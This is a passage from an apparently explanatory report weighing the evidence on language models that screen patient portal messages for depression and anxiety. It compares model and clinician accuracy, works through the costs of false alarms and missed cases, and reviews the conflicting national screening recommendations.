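Agreement was also difficult because many patients had several disorders at once, and depression overlaps with most of them. Agreement would have been higher if the trials had compared severely depressed people with healthy volunteers, just as clear-cut messages make a language model look more reliable than it is.

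Helena Kraemer and other members of the field trial team argued in 2012, before the results came out, that a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4 would be acceptable, since repeated diagnoses in other branches of medicine often agree no better. Robert Spitzer, who had led the work on DSM-III, and two colleagues reasonably objected that this bar was too low. A patient who sees two doctors has two separate interviews, so 0.28 describes ordinary care better than 0.80 does, whatever the reason for the low agreement.

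Agreement between people who read the same message limits how well a model can reproduce a psychiatrist's labels, while agreement between separate interviews of the same patient limits how often an interview will confirm the model's flag. If one psychiatrist interviews a flagged patient and finds no depression, another might have found it.

### Clinicians reading the same text

Psychiatrists can agree well on the same text if they practise first. In *Measuring Depression Severity With Clinical Global Impression–Severity Scale Scores From Clinical Notes* (Li, Zirikly and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated how ill patients with major depression were, on a scale from 1 to 7, from notes that other psychiatrists had written. They first rated 70 practice notes and discussed the ten on which they differed by two points or more. On 77 new notes, the weighted kappa between pairs of raters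 was 0.77 to 0.78. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those from the field trials.

GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had a kappa of 0.85 against the average rating of three psychiatrists. This doesn't show that it is better than a psychiatrist, because a fourth psychiatrist as consistent as the other three would, by a rough estimate, have scored about 0.84. An average is steadier than one person's ratings, so any sensible rater will agree with it more closely than with an individual. GPT-4o's agreement with individual psychiatrists ranged from 0.70 to 0.83, compared with 0.50 to 0.68 for Llama 4, which is free to download.

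This good result depended on long texts. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.92 on notes of about 1,000 words or more and 0.72 on shorter ones. The notes also contained a psychiatrist's observations and conclusions, while a portal message contains only what the patient chose to write. GPT-4o was also grading an illness already known to be present.

Agreement that raters reach on practice messages may not carry over to new short texts from patients. In *Cloud vs. On-Premise Large Language Models for Urgent Patient-Portal Message Screening*, Moura Junior, Gallani and colleagues asked five neurologists to mark portal messages from an epilepsy clinic as urgent or not. The neurologists practised on 50 messages until their kappa reached at least 0.80, then read 503 more. All five agreed on 76.3% of those.

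Agreement on the urgent messages was much weaker. The published scores imply that a majority of the five readers called about 60 of the 503 messages urgent, and that all five agreed on only 13 of those. If all five read every message, their kappa on the 503 was between about 0.4 and 0.6, somewhat higher than the 0.38 that van Buchem and colleagues found among the readers of cancer messages. Urgency in epilepsy is probably easier to define than concern about depression.

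### An expert panel as the judge

In August 2026, the German medical journal Deutsches Ärzteblatt reported on the study by Lenz and colleagues, which scored models and clinicians against an expert panel. The headline, *Künstliche Intelligenz erkennt psychiatrische Symptome ähnlich gut wie junge klinisch Tätige*, translates as "AI recognises psychiatric symptoms about as well as young clinicians".

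The headline is fair, but the clinicians' accuracy varied widely, from 36% to 89%, and two clinicians who rated the same interview agreed on only 65.4% of the items. Half had three years' experience in psychiatry or less. GPT-5.1, at 72% accuracy, did better than about 64% of the clinicians. On the depression interview, it scored 81% against the average clinician's 79%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

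Lenz and colleagues also picked GPT-5.1 because it did best on these same three interviews, which tends to make the winner look better than it is. The ten models averaged between 61% and 63%, below the clinicians' 68%.

The clinicians' most common answer for each item gave 69 errors in 300, fewer than GPT-5.1's 84. On the depression interview, the clinicians as a group made 11 errors and GPT-5.1 made 20. Each GPT-5.1 answer was also the majority of three runs, but three runs of one model probably share more mistakes than 40 or 50 people do.

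A clinic rarely has 40 clinicians to ask, so the team also simulated a more practical use. It paired clinicians at random and looked at the items on which they disagreed, about 35% of the total. On the depression interview, picking one of the two answers at random was right 42% of the time, while GPT-5.1's answer was right about 69% of the time and a board-certified psychiatrist's about 63%. On the schizophrenia interview, the psychiatrists were right more often than GPT-5.1. Only a few senior clinicians took part, so their comparison with the model is rough, but a third opinion from either clearly helped.

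### When psychiatrists side with the model

A model's apparent errors may be errors in the reference standard, and psychiatrists can check this by rereading the texts. In *DepressLLM*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained models on recordings in which 3,699 people in South Korea described happy and distressing memories. The labels were the speakers' own PHQ-9 scores, and the main analysis counted a score of 5 or more as depression, rather than the usual 10.

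Two psychiatrists reviewed 16 cases in which the model was very confident but its classification differed from the questionnaire result. In 12, both psychiatrists agreed with the model's classification. In ten of these, they saw signs of depression in someone who had scored below 5 on the questionnaire. They suggested that some of these people expressed distress through bodily symptoms or had little awareness of their own mood. One speaker had asked, "Isn't everyone like this?" The psychiatrists judged the other two people not depressed, as the model had. Those two had scored 5 and 6, so the usual cutoff of 10 would also have classified them as not depressed.

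The psychiatrists disagreed with each other about the remaining four. In one, the speaker often mentioned panic and depression. One psychiatrist thought the symptoms were in the past and found no depression, while the other found severe depression.

These results show that the model is not always wrong when it disagrees with the PHQ-9, but the review's design favoured the model. Both psychiatrists co-wrote the paper, and they saw the model's explanations when they judged its answers. They also reviewed only the cases where the model and the questionnaire disagreed. Both might have rejected the shared answer in some of the cases where the two agreed.

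The psychiatrists and the model also read the same stories, and a sad story can mislead both. The PHQ-9 covers the past two weeks, but the speakers were describing memories that could be decades old. Even when the psychiatrists accepted the model's label, they often thought it had given too much weight to past events, such as the death of one speaker's son. In several cases they wanted the model to be less confident because the story included little about the person's current mood, which a psychiatrist would have asked about in person.

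### What primary care doctors recognise without help

Most flags will go to people who aren't psychiatrists, so primary care doctors' accuracy matters as much as specialists' agreement. In *Clinical diagnosis of depression in primary care* (2009), Alex Mitchell, Amol Vaze and Sanjay Rao pooled 41 studies, covering 50,371 patients, that checked general practitioners' unaided judgement against a structured or semi-structured interview. The doctors recognised depression in 47% of the patients who had it and recorded it in the notes of 34%. In the 19 studies that also counted false alarms, sensitivity was 50% and specificity 81%.

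Among 100 patients of whom 20 are depressed, a doctor with those error rates would identify ten of the depressed patients, miss the other ten, and wrongly suspect depression in about 15 of the rest. Doctors were more accurate when they had several months to form a view than when researchers judged them on one visit, so some of the missed patients are found later.

Llama 3.1 405B's recall of 0.95 on diabetes messages isn't directly comparable with a doctor's 0.50, because the two were measured against different standards. The doctors had to match the results of diagnostic interviews with everyone they saw, while the model had to match a psychiatrist's opinion of messages that two readers had agreed were clear.

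The test by Zhu and colleagues allows a fairer, though rougher, comparison with general practitioners because its labels also came from a structured diagnostic interview. The models' Matthews correlation coefficients ranged from 0.16 to 0.38, and the general practitioners' pooled figures give a coefficient of about 0.30. The patients, the conditions and the share of people who were ill all differed, so this shows only that the models and the doctors scored in the same range against interview diagnoses.

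The low rate of recording also makes it more likely that scoring against the chart understated Llama's performance in the heart study, although Stanford's charts may be more complete than those in the pooled studies.

None of the six studies measured how often doctors or nurses notice depression in portal messages. The 47% comes from face-to-face care, where a doctor can see that a patient looks exhausted. Recognition could well be lower in a busy inbox, though a nurse with time to reread a message might do better than a doctor in a ten-minute visit.

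### What the pooled evidence says

The most thorough review of the research is *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (August 2026). It covers studies up to March 2026 and includes 66 that tested general-purpose models on mental health tasks. Of these, 37 used invented cases or simulations, 22 used existing records, and seven were prospective, meaning that researchers collected the data or ran the model live.

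Only two of the seven prospective studies dealt with screening or diagnosis. One, with a very small sample, compared a GPT-based conversation with clinicians' diagnoses and found that the conversation did better than the Patient Health Questionnaire. In the other, a model rated how positive or negative people's short written answers were, and the ratings helped predict whether their depression would soon worsen. The texts in the review's screening studies include interviews, diaries, hospital notes and questionnaire answers, but the review does not list portal messages.

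The reviewers could pool sensitivity and specificity from only eight studies. For GPT-4, they had four estimates:

| GPT-4 | Pooled estimate | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.83 | 0.38 to 0.97 | 0.02 to 1.00 |
| Specificity | 0.77 | 0.52 to 0.91 | 0.10 to 0.99 |

The confidence interval means that if researchers ran many studies like these four, the average sensitivity would probably lie between 0.38 and 0.97. The prediction interval is for the sensitivity in a single new study, so it also allows for how much studies differ from one another. It is the relevant interval for a clinic testing GPT-4 on its own patients, because that test would be a new study.

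With an interval from 0.02 to 1.00, the clinic might find that GPT-4 catches every case or almost none, and neither result would contradict the earlier studies. This doesn't mean that a sensitivity of 0.02 is likely. The interval is so wide partly because the four results disagreed strongly, and partly because four results are too few to show how large the disagreement usually is. About 91% of the variation in sensitivity was beyond what chance would explain. To allow for the small number of results, the standard calculation multiplies the estimated spread by about 4.3, compared with about 2 for a large collection of studies.

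The four estimates also measured different things. The reviewers had too few studies of any one condition, so they grouped depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress and suicide risk. They warn against reading the pooled figures as accuracy for any single disorder. Some studies used questionnaires as the reference standard, and others used clinicians' diagnoses or labels written into invented cases.

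GPT-3.5, an older model, had lower pooled sensitivity (0.70) than GPT-4 but much higher specificity (0.96). The figures come from partly different studies, with different patients and cutoffs, so they don't establish that GPT-4 raises more false alarms. The prediction interval for GPT-3.5's specificity, 0.95 to 0.96, is also implausibly narrow, because results varied far more across the studies behind it than chance would explain.

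The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as low for screening and diagnosis, and moderate for documentation, such as summarising sessions or extracting facts from notes, where the answer is already in the text. Their findings fit the six tests here. Models do best when somebody has already asked the questions and written down the replies, and are least reliable when they must infer a patient's state from a few lines about something else.

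### Tested models and current ones

None of the models in the table at the start of this section is newer than January 2025. The August 2026 review has the same problem. It reports that few studies covered recent models, and its examples of recent ones include GPT-4o, which came out in 2024. As of the end of 2026, companies have replaced nearly all of these models, several more than once.

Researchers have tested models released in 2026 on real patient messages, but apparently not for depression or anxiety. The closest examples are the Medicaid test by Basu and colleagues, which covered medical hazards of all kinds, and Sona's alerts for suicidal thoughts, which came from conversations with a chatbot.

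The most recent result on portal messages from a specialist clinic comes from a 2025 epilepsy study by Moura Junior and colleagues, in which GPT-5 flagged all 13 messages that the five neurologists unanimously called urgent. It also flagged 48 that all five considered not urgent, so its precision was 0.21. The older GPT-4o found the same 13 with 31 false alarms. With only 13 urgent messages, the true recall of either model could be as low as 0.75.

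Newer models can be better at this task, but they aren't necessarily. In Lenz and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1 scored 70% without extra instructions and GPT-4o mini scored 62%. Moon and colleagues compared how well models with no special training ranked people by depression, using the usual PHQ-9 cutoff. The AUROC was 0.66 for GPT-3.5, 0.73 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for GPT-4.5. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the speakers' stories raised its AUROC to 0.85, a much larger gain than the one from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5.

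A more capable model should be better at following a whole message, as the difficult diabetes messages required, but it still can't recover what a patient left out. It may also flag more or fewer messages than the model it replaces, as GPT-5 did in the epilepsy clinic, so a clinic would have to recheck error rates each time it changed models.

Running current models on the Stanford messages would be the quickest way to narrow the gap. Kim and colleagues published the 39 difficult messages with their labels in September 2025 and promised to release the other 606. But newer models may have been trained on the messages and their labels, which would inflate their scores. Newly collected messages would avoid that problem, and would be more useful if two psychiatrists labelled each one independently and the clinic's nurses recorded what they had noticed unaided.

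## What false alarms and missed cases cost

On the clear-cut diabetes messages, Llama 3.1 405B missed few positives but raised many false alarms, while OpenAI's o1 raised hardly any false alarms but missed nearly a third of the positives. To choose between them, a clinic needs to know how each kind of error affects patients and staff, how many of its messages are truly positive, and whether patients get better once someone notices their depression. Both models date from 2024, but a clinic can do the same calculation for any newer model whose error rates it has measured.

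### What a miss costs the patient

Chronically ill people who are also depressed tend to have worse physical health. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that people with diabetes and depression or anxiety face higher risks of hospital admission, disability, complications and death. According to Angeli and colleagues, depressed patients died at about 2.4 times the rate of others after a heart attack (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.7) and at 1.75 times the rate in chronic heart failure (1.33 to 2.30). Poorer self-care probably explains part of this. Depressed people with heart failure follow fluid and diet limits less closely, take less part in exercise programmes and return to hospital more often.

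A missed case harms the patient only to the extent that treatment would have helped, and in trials of heart patients, treating depression has mostly not saved lives. ENRICHD, the largest trial that Angeli and colleagues summarise, enrolled about 2,480 people who had had a heart attack and were depressed or had little social support. Those who received cognitive behavioural therapy, with an antidepressant where needed, felt better, but they died or had another heart attack about as often as the others (hazard ratio 1.01, confidence interval 0.86 to 1.18). In MOOD-HF, a heart failure trial, the antidepressant escitalopram didn't even improve mood more than a placebo did. The main exception is a Korean trial of about 300 patients, in which six months of escitalopram lowered the rate of major cardiac events over more than eight years by about 31% (confidence interval 4% to 51%). That estimate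 is too uncertain for a clinic to count a missed case as a shortened life.

The better-supported harm from missed cases is time spent unwell. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), a panel of medical experts that grades preventive care, reports in *Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2023) that only 35% of adults with a depressive disorder get care within a year of its onset. Its *Anxiety Disorders in Adults* (2023) reports longer delays for anxiety, with 11% getting care in the first year and a median of 23 years until treatment starts. Across 59 studies in primary care, psychotherapy lowered depression scores by about 0.4 standard deviations compared with control groups.

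Suicide is the worst possible result of a missed case, though it is rare. The USPSTF reports that 83% of people who die by suicide had seen someone in primary care in the previous year, but only 24% had a mental health diagnosis in their records in the month before they died. Nobody knows how many of these people send their clinic a message that hints at the danger. The USPSTF also found too little evidence to say whether screening for suicide risk does more good than harm.

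### What a false alarm costs

Most false alarms should take a nurse a minute. The nurse opens a message from a woman who says she is panicking about Thursday's blood test, sees that the woman only wants the result, and moves on. If the message is unclear, the nurse has to call, and the patient has to explain that she is fine.

A wrong diagnosis is a less likely result of a false alarm, but it lasts longer. Angeli and colleagues warn that clinicians can mistake a passing reaction to a frightening diagnosis for major depression. They also warn that doctors may attribute tiredness, breathlessness and chest discomfort to a mood disorder in women with undetected heart disease. A mistaken entry in the chart would make that error more likely.

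Some people who are wrongly diagnosed will get medication. The USPSTF reports that the odds of a serious adverse event were 1.39 times as high with SSRIs, the most common type of antidepressant, as with placebo, although few patients had one. Among adults up to 65, 0.7% of people on newer antidepressants attempted suicide, compared with 0.3% on placebo. A depressed patient may reasonably accept a risk of that size to feel better, but someone who was never depressed takes the same risk without that benefit.

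Clinics can't assume that well-meant contact is harmless. The USPSTF describes a trial of 18,882 adults whose answers to the PHQ-9's question on thoughts of death or self-harm indicated a higher risk. A low-intensity online course in coping skills raised the rate of suicide attempts by 29% compared with usual care (confidence interval 2% to 64%), and a care management programme made no difference. A Canadian trial of nurse-led support after heart attacks enrolled patients whether or not they were depressed. Among the women, 10.3% of those who received the support died, compared with 5.4% of those who did not. That difference could just about be due to chance.

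Patients may also write less freely once they know that a program checks their messages for signs of distress. If the woman gets a call about her mental health because she wrote "panicking", she may stick to bare facts next time, and the clinic could lose medical detail as well as emotional clues. None of the six tests measured whether patients held back or how quickly staff tired of false alarms. Of the 17 depression screening trials that the USPSTF reviewed, only one looked for harms, and it found none among 462 new mothers.

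### Ten thousand messages

Precision, the share of flagged messages that are flagged correctly, depends on a model's recall, its false-positive rate and how common positive messages are. Recall times the number of positive messages gives the number of correct flags, and the false-positive rate times the number of negative messages gives the number of false alarms.

Suppose a diabetes clinic receives 10,000 messages and 2% of them, or 200, would worry a psychiatrist. This assumed rate is well below the 10% in the cancer messages.

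On the clear-cut messages, Llama 405B had a recall of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of about 9%. In this inbox it would find 190 of the 200 and miss 10, but also flag 882 of the 9,800 harmless messages, so only 18% of its flags would be right. o1 had a recall of 0.68 and wrongly flagged at most one message in 300, so its true false-positive rate is probably between 0 and 1%. At that rate, it would find 136 messages, miss 64 and raise at most 98 false alarms, so at least 58% of its flags would be right.

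The table repeats the calculation for other shares of positive messages.

| Truly positive | Llama 405B: found / missed | Llama 405B: false alarms | Llama 405B: precision | o1: found / missed | o1: false alarms | o1: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 48 / 2 | 896 | 5% | 34 / 16 | 0–100 | 25–100% |
| 2% | 190 / 10 | 882 | 18% | 136 / 64 | 0–98 | 58–100% |
| 5% | 475 / 25 | 855 | 36% | 340 / 160 | 0–95 | 78–100% |
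| 10% | 950 / 50 | 810 | 54% | 680 / 320 | 0–90 | 88–100% |

The number of false alarms from Llama hardly changes between rows, because nearly all messages are harmless in each. A clinic can therefore predict how much work the false alarms will cause without knowing how many of its patients are depressed, but it needs that number to predict how much good the work will do.

The workload depends on what staff do with each flag. Cerebral's specialists usually needed a minute or less to judge one. At a minute each, reviewing Llama's 1,072 flags would take about 18 hours and reviewing o1's would take at most four. If a nurse called every flagged patient and spent 15 minutes on each, Llama's flags would take 268 hours and o1's at most 59.

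### Adding difficult messages

These calculations assume that the harmless messages are as easy as those in the main Stanford test, which contained no emotional keywords. Some harmless messages in the clinic's inbox will contain them. On the 25 difficult negatives, at least three of the six models wrongly flagged 40% or more. The rates for Llama 405B and o1 can't be determined from the published scores, so the next table assumes 40% for both. DeepSeek R1, from January 2025, wrongly flagged 16% of the difficult negatives and 1% of the easy ones, and found 84% of the positives in the main test. The table uses each model's recall from the main test and still assumes that 2% of all messages are positive.

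| Share of harmless messages that are difficult | Llama 405B: false alarms (precision) | o1: false alarms (precision) | DeepSeek R1: false alarms (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 882 (18%) | 0–98 (58–100%) | 98 (63%) |
| 10% | 1,186 (14%) | 392–480 (22–26%) | 245 (41%) |
| 20% | 1,490 (11%) | 784–862 (14–15%) | 392 (30%) |

If one harmless message in ten contains an emotional word and o1 handles such messages as badly as assumed, about three quarters of its flags would be wrong. Its near-perfect precision in the main test would then be almost useless for predicting its precision in a clinic. DeepSeek R1 does better, though its 16% figure is rough because it comes from 25 messages.

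### When staff rely on silence

A missed case does no new harm if staff read messages as carefully as they did before using the model. For example, nurses working without the model might notice half of the 200 positive messages, roughly the rate at which general practitioners recognise depression face to face. If the nurses' misses are unrelated to the model's, they would still catch 32 of the 64 messages that o1 misses. The clinic would then find 168 in all, compared with 100 before.

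The result changes if nurses come to assume that unflagged messages are safe and stop checking them. The clinic then finds only the 136 patients whom o1 flags and misses 32 whom the nurses would otherwise have noticed, so the program makes care worse for those 32.

The clinic still gains overall in this example, because o1 finds more positive messages than the nurses did. A stricter model could leave the clinic worse off. DeepSeek R1 probably found only about a third of the positive messages when it had to fill in the PHQ-4. The total found would fall from 100 to 67 if the nurses relied on such a model, and rise to about 133 if they kept reading carefully themselves. The estimate of 133 is probably too high, because a message that only hints at distress is easy for both the nurse and the model to miss.

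So a clinic that wants a strict model has more reason to keep its staff reading messages. It could leave unflagged messages unmarked, since a label such as "no concerns found" could make it look as if somebody had checked them. It could also occasionally compare what nurses notice unaided with what they noticed before.

### Net benefit

F1 counts a false alarm and a miss as equally bad. Net benefit, a measure that statisticians use to compare medical tests, lets the clinic set the exchange rate:

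net benefit = (true positives − false positives ÷ *k*) ÷ number of messages

Here *k* is the number of false alarms the clinic would accept to find one more case. A program that never flags anything has a net benefit of zero, so a negative net benefit means the clinic would be better off without the model.

Llama 405B finds 190 cases and raises 882 false alarms per 10,000 messages. With *k* at 20, 20 false alarms cancel out one found case, so the model scores 190 − 882 ÷ 20, or about 146 per 10,000 messages (0.0146 per message). With *k* at 4, the same false alarms cancel out about 220 found cases, more than the model's 190. The figures below are for the inbox with 2% positive messages and no difficult ones.

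| Net benefit per 10,000 messages | 20 false alarms per found case | 4 false alarms per found case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 146 | −31 |
| OpenAI o1 | 131 to 136 | 112 to 136 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 163 | 144 |

Llama finds 54 more cases than o1, but it raises at least 838 more flags, and only about 6% of those extra flags are correct. If a missed case is counted as 20 times as bad as a false alarm, Llama does better than o1. If it is counted as 4 times as bad, o1 does much better. The two models are about equal at 15 or 16 times.

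The point at which the two models are equally good also depends on how common positive messages are. If 5% of messages are positive, Llama becomes the better choice over o1 once finding a case is worth about six false alarms. That threshold falls to about three if 10% are positive and rises to about 60 if only 0.5% are. Two clinics that weigh found cases against false alarms in the same way could therefore rightly choose different models if positive messages are more common at one of them.

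DeepSeek R1 does better than the other two models in the table, although it had neither the best F1 nor the best precision in the main test. It stays ahead of Llama unless a clinic would accept more than about 36 false alarms for each case found. Its lead over o1 is less secure, because its three false alarms on 300 messages are compatible with a false-positive rate of nearly 3%. At that rate, o1 would be the better choice for a clinic that accepts only four false alarms per case.

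The formula does not determine *k*. Cerebral's staff chose 20 for crisis messages, but the figure should surely be lower for ordinary low mood. It should also depend on what follows a flag, since a clinic that only reads the message can tolerate more false alarms than one that calls every patient. Finding a case does little good if the patient then waits a year for treatment, so the value of *k* also depends partly on whether screening helps patients.

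### Does finding depression make patients better?

*Effect of Depression Screening After Acute Coronary Syndromes on Quality of Life* (Kronish, Moise and colleagues, 2020), the most relevant trial for heart patients, enrolled 1,500 people who had been in hospital with a heart attack or unstable angina in the previous year and had no history of depression. A third filled in the PHQ-8, and if they scored 10 or more, the team told their doctor and offered treatment. Another third also filled it in, but the team told their doctor about high scores without offering treatment. The rest had no screening. Over 18 months, the three groups had the same change in quality of life and almost the same number of days free of depression (343, 351 and 339). Deaths and other harms didn't differ either.

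Only 71 of the 1,000 people screened had a positive result, or about 35 in each group of 500. By a rough calculation, the true gain from screening and treatment could have been as large as 26 depression-free days per person, averaged over the whole group. Since only the 7% who screened positive could gain anything, that would be about a year for each of them. The trial therefore can't rule out that treatment helped those few patients a great deal. It does show that screening heart patients without a history of depression finds few cases and makes no measurable difference to the group as a whole.

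A British trial comes closer to testing what a flag would do in a busy clinic. Beck, Hamel and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Screening for depression among the general adult population*, a review for Canada's national panel on preventive care. When a patient came in with osteoarthritis, a prompt on the general practitioner's screen suggested two questions about depression and two about anxiety. Control practices got a prompt about pain only, and neither group got extra treatment. After a year, among the 1,412 patients who had returned questionnaires, depression scores were no better in the practices prompted to ask about depression and anxiety, and if anything slightly worse (by 0.10 standard deviations, −0.03 to 0.23). So many patients dropped out that Beck and colleagues consider the result very uncertain.

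Of the three trials that Beck and colleagues accepted, only one, from Hong Kong, had a positive result. Among 462 women with two-month-old babies, staff identified probable depression in 36% of those who filled in a questionnaire and 6% of those who had the usual assessment. Four months later, the women who had filled in the questionnaire were 41% less likely than the others to score as possibly depressed. Beck and colleagues doubt the size of this effect because of the trial's cutoffs and selective reporting.

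For anxiety, the USPSTF found two trials that tested screening directly, with 918 people in total. Neither showed any difference in symptoms after 13 to 22 weeks.

### Why the national bodies disagree

In 2023, the USPSTF recommended depression screening for all adults and anxiety screening for adults up to 64. Both recommendations got a grade B, meaning the panel is moderately certain of a moderate benefit. It found insufficient evidence on anxiety screening for people 65 and over. Three quarters of the heart patients in the Stanford study were in that age group.

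In October 2025, the Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care came to the opposite view. Its *Depression in Adults (Update) (2025)* strongly recommends against screening adults for depression with a questionnaire and a cutoff, though it rates the certainty of the evidence as very low. The UK National Screening Committee does not recommend routine screening either, according to Beck and colleagues. *A Single, One-Off Measure of Depression and Anxiety Predicts Future Symptoms* reports that the payment scheme for British general practices included depression screening from 2006 but later dropped it.

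The disagreement is mostly about which trials to count. The USPSTF used 17 trials with 18,437 participants. In a pooled analysis of eight, screening lowered the odds of depression about six months later by 40% (27% to 50%). But only four of the 17 had a control group without screening. In the others, everyone filled in the questionnaire and only the intervention group's clinicians saw the results. Most of the programmes also added care that the control group didn't get, such as a care manager.

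Beck and colleagues accepted a trial only if both groups could get the same treatment, because otherwise any benefit might come from the extra care rather than the questionnaire. That left three trials, and they excluded the group in the heart trial that had been offered treatment. A hospital that plans to hire a care manager along with the software can take some encouragement from the American evidence, but the Canadian evidence is more relevant to one that plans only to add flags to an inbox. The participants in the American trials were also 93% women, many of them new mothers, so they were very different from typical heart patients.

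The USPSTF leaves cost out of its grades, but the Canadian panel worries that following up false alarms would take resources from people already known to need care. It estimates that if 100 people fill in the PHQ-9, the questionnaire will correctly flag 9, miss 2 and falsely flag 13. When the Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care (2025) published comments on its draft, one reviewer objected that the vast majority of patients would never have further psychiatric assessment. That would save specialists' time, but more of the 13 people falsely flagged might then get a diagnosis or a prescription without that assessment.

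The American position could change. The US health department named eight new members to the task force in September (HHS, *Secretary Kennedy Announces New Appointments to U.S. Preventive Services Task Force*, 2026). AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026) reports that the panel met in November to discuss recommendations for the first time since March 2025. The panel discussed perinatal depression but not screening adults in general. Members also proposed a working group on cost-effectiveness. Most insurers must cover services graded A or B at no charge to the patient, so including cost in the grades would have large consequences.

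Heart specialists have mostly favoured screening their patients for depression, and did so before any trial supported it. The American Heart Association recommended it in 2008, but *Does Evidence Support the American Heart Association's Recommendation to Screen Patients*, which searched the literature up to the end of 2011, found no trial of its effect on depression. *Depression Following Acute Coronary Syndrome* notes that the association and the American Academy of Family Physicians both recommend screening, but that the usefulness of routine screening remains debatable. However, only 37% of the 65 cardiovascular guidelines in an analysis cited by Kumar and Banerjee recommended it.

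No panel has made recommendations about programs that read patient messages. The American and Canadian recommendations are about people who show no recognised signs of depression, and a patient who writes that he doesn't see the point any more has shown such a sign. The Canadian panel also wants clinicians to stay alert to these signs, and a model that flags such a sentence could help them. But a clinic that runs the model on every message is screening all its portal users, and screening them again with each new message, so it faces the same problem of false alarms.

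A trial of repeated screening would therefore be especially useful. Zandbergen, Jansen and colleagues (2024) have planned one in Rotterdam, described in *A mobile-based randomized controlled trial on the feasibility and effectiveness of screening*. Two groups will fill in the PHQ-9 on their phones every four weeks for a year, and a third group won't.

### Precision or recall

One argument for precision is alert fatigue, in which staff who see too many false alarms start to dismiss correct flags as well. Llama 405B correctly flags 190 cases and o1 flags 136. If nurses dismiss more than 28% of Llama's correct flags after seeing hundreds of false alarms, but act on all of o1's, the clinic finds fewer patients with Llama. Treatment is also scarce. Kumar and Banerjee report that over 35% of Americans live in areas short of mental health professionals, so flagging more patients may only lengthen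 the wait.

A strict model that misses a depressed patient in one message may still flag a later one. If the patient writes three messages that would worry a psychiatrist, and o1's errors are unrelated, o1 has a 97% chance of flagging at least one. But the errors will often be related, because a patient who plays down her troubles in one message probably does so in the next.

Favoring recall means catching more true cases even if that produces more false alarms. The argument for it is that a nurse can correct a false alarm in a minute, but nobody goes back to a message the model didn't flag. This argument is weaker if the nurse has to call the patient about each flag instead of settling most of them by reading the message. It is stronger for patients the clinic rarely sees, because a message may be the only sign of depression or anxiety the clinic gets.

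On these figures, precision matters more for a clinic that has no spare staff and no quick route to treatment. A clinic with a care manager can handle more false alarms, especially if it sends the PHQ-9 to everyone Llama flags before calling them. At 85% sensitivity and specificity, 162 of the 190 true cases would score 10 or more, as would 132 of the 882 false alarms. Calling only those patients would raise precision from 18% to 55%. The real gain would be smaller, because patients who are wrongly flagged are often under strain and so also score higher on questionnaires. If fewer than about 84% of patients return the form and nobody follows up with the rest, the clinic would find fewer cases than it would have with o1 alone.
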